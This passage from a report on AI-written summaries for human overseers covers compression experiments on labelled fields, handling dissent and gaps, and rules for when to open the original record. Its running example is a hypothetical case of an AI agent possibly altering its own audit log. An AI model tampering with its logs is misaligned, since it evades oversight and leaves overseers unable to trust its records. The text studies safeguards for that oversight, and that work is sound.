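The full template also has a field for when the claim held. A model compressed each version, along with seven other notes, to a total of either 25 or 12 words. A second model then read only the compressed text and decided whether the claim appeared as established fact, as qualified, or not at all. Each version went through 360 trials per model.

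| Claims still qualified after compression | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Bracketed remark | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | 15.8 (10.8–20.6) | 15.3 (8.9–21.9) |

A replication on Haiku, with the prediction fixed in advance, found a difference of 15.6 points. Lengthening the bracketed remark didn't help, so the labelled version's extra words do not explain the result. The error that would mislead an overseer most is storing the claim as plain fact. At the 25-word limit, Haiku did this in 28% of trials with the bracketed remark and 11% with the labelled fields.

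The word limits were extreme. In earlier tests with looser limits, the strongest model kept the qualification in both forms every time, so the fields could not improve the result. Results also depended on the choice of claims. With only ten claims, all from office work, the difference was 3.7 points and could have been due to chance. Even with the fields, Haiku lost the qualification or the whole claim in about 70% of trials. The fields are therefore an easy improvement for text that will be summarised again, but they don't remove the need to keep the original.

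Kwon measured what a model preserves, not what a person notices. Fields may also help human readers, because an empty field is visible. Kwon compares them to the grammar of languages that require speakers to mark whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone. In English, Summary C ("The gaps in the record were deliberate") reads like a complete sentence, but with "Speaker: none given" next to it, the reader can see that the speaker is missing.

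The certainty field needs a short list of plain labels, because people in Belem and colleagues' study agreed only weakly about how certain a sentence sounds. Printing the original words beside the label lets readers judge the certainty for themselves.

### Keeping dissent, exceptions and gaps

Labelled fields worked worst when sources disagreed. Seven of Kwon's claims involved such disagreement, and for these, labelled fields had almost no advantage on Sonnet. A single "source" field forces two people's positions back into one clause, where the compressor can drop one of them.

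News summaries have a similar fault. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), 11 of the 19 summary sentences that contradicted their articles did so through an attribution error, and only one through an invented claim. The attribution errors often arose when a summariser combined speakers, turning "A said X" and "B said Y" into "A and B said X and Y". The remedy for both faults is to give every speaker a separate row, even if this makes the summary longer.

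The compaction studies found that summaries often drop exceptions, so exceptions need their own section. If the summariser must fill in a section such as "Exceptions and limits", even if only with "none found", a checker at least has a definite statement to test.

The summary should also list what nobody examined. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that existing displays don't meet this need, and they mention information that an agent searched for but didn't find and sources that it never opened. For an inspection report, the list might include missing files, witnesses who declined to speak and periods that the inspectors didn't cover.

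### When to open the record

A reader's own sense of doubt is a poor guide to which cases need a closer look, since participants in the third agent study were more confident when they missed errors with the new interface. Rules based on the content of the case are safer. An overseer could have to open the original record whenever:

- the answer depends on a claim that is hedged, disputed or made by only one person;
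- a checker finds a contradiction between the summary and any part of the record;
- material that could change the answer is missing;
- the decision would be hard to reverse.

A second review of doubtful summaries can be worth the effort. The Home Office sends any summary that fails or raises a concern to a second review, and Illingworth reports that 30 of 56 failed again. The other 26 presumably passed, which suggests that one reader's verdict is unreliable in borderline cases.

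These rules can't catch a summary that leaves out every sign of trouble. For example, a summary of the audit-log report that mentioned only the reviewers' finding would contain no hedge or dispute. The overseer also needs to open a random sample of the cases the rules don't select.

### The audit-log summary rewritten

Here is a summary of the audit-log report that follows these choices:

> Question: Did the agent alter the audit log?
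>
> Answer: The review did not settle this.

| Words of the report | Who vouches for it | Certainty | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The reviewers found no evidence that the agent had altered the audit log." | The reviewers | Nothing found, which does not clear the agent | Sentence 1 |
| "Two of nine sessions could not be recovered, so tampering may have gone unseen." | The report's author | Loss of sessions: stated as fact. Tampering: possible | Sentence 2 |
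| "One contractor said the gaps were deliberate." | One contractor | Unconfirmed allegation | Sentence 3 |

> The contents of two of the nine sessions are unknown, and the report does not include the reviewers' view of the contractor's allegation. Overseers should open the full record before closing the case, shutting down the agent or accusing anyone.

This makes little sense for a three-sentence report, because the summary is longer than its source. But a summary of a 50-page report might still fit on one page, since most sentences in a long report aren't relevant to the question.

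In this form, the model writes only the answer, the labels and the closing lines, and a program copies the rest. The model could still make the same mistake as Summary B and write "Answer: The agent did not alter the audit log." But the sentence about the two lost sessions would be directly below, so an overseer or an entailment check could check the answer against it. The form gives less protection against a poor choice of quotations. If the model left out the second row and the line on limits, nothing on the page would show that sessions were missing.

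Nobody has tested this whole form on people. A fair test would give officials mock cases with planted errors, some in ordinary summaries and some in this form, and score their decisions. Measuring only their speed and confidence would repeat the mistake the third agent study warns against.

### Time saved and errors let through

Whether a summary is worth using depends on how much time it saves and how much harm a wrong decision does. The Home Office's summaries saved 23 minutes a case. Suppose that, in every 1,000 cases, an official who relied on summaries alone would make 20 wrong decisions that reading the transcript would have prevented, and that checking the quoted passages in context takes six minutes and prevents 16 of them. These error figures are invented, since neither the pilot nor the later checks measured them.

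| What the official reads | Hours saved per 1,000 cases | Wrong decisions caused by summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 383 | 20 |
| Summary and linked passages | 283 | 4 |
| Full transcript | 0 | 0 |

Checking the passages takes 100 hours and prevents 16 wrong decisions, or about six hours per decision prevented. Reading every transcript in full takes another 283 hours and prevents the last four, or about 71 hours each. Even six hours may be too much for the minutes of a routine meeting, but it is clearly worthwhile when an agent might be tampering with its own logs, and 71 hours may be worthwhile then as well.

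In an asylum case, a wrong refusal could send someone back to persecution, and preventing that is worth 71 hours of official time. On these figures, caseworkers should read the whole transcript, as the minister says they must, and use the summary to find the relevant parts. The department should expect this to save much less than 23 minutes a case. If it still saves the full 23 minutes, it should find out which pages caseworkers have stopped reading.
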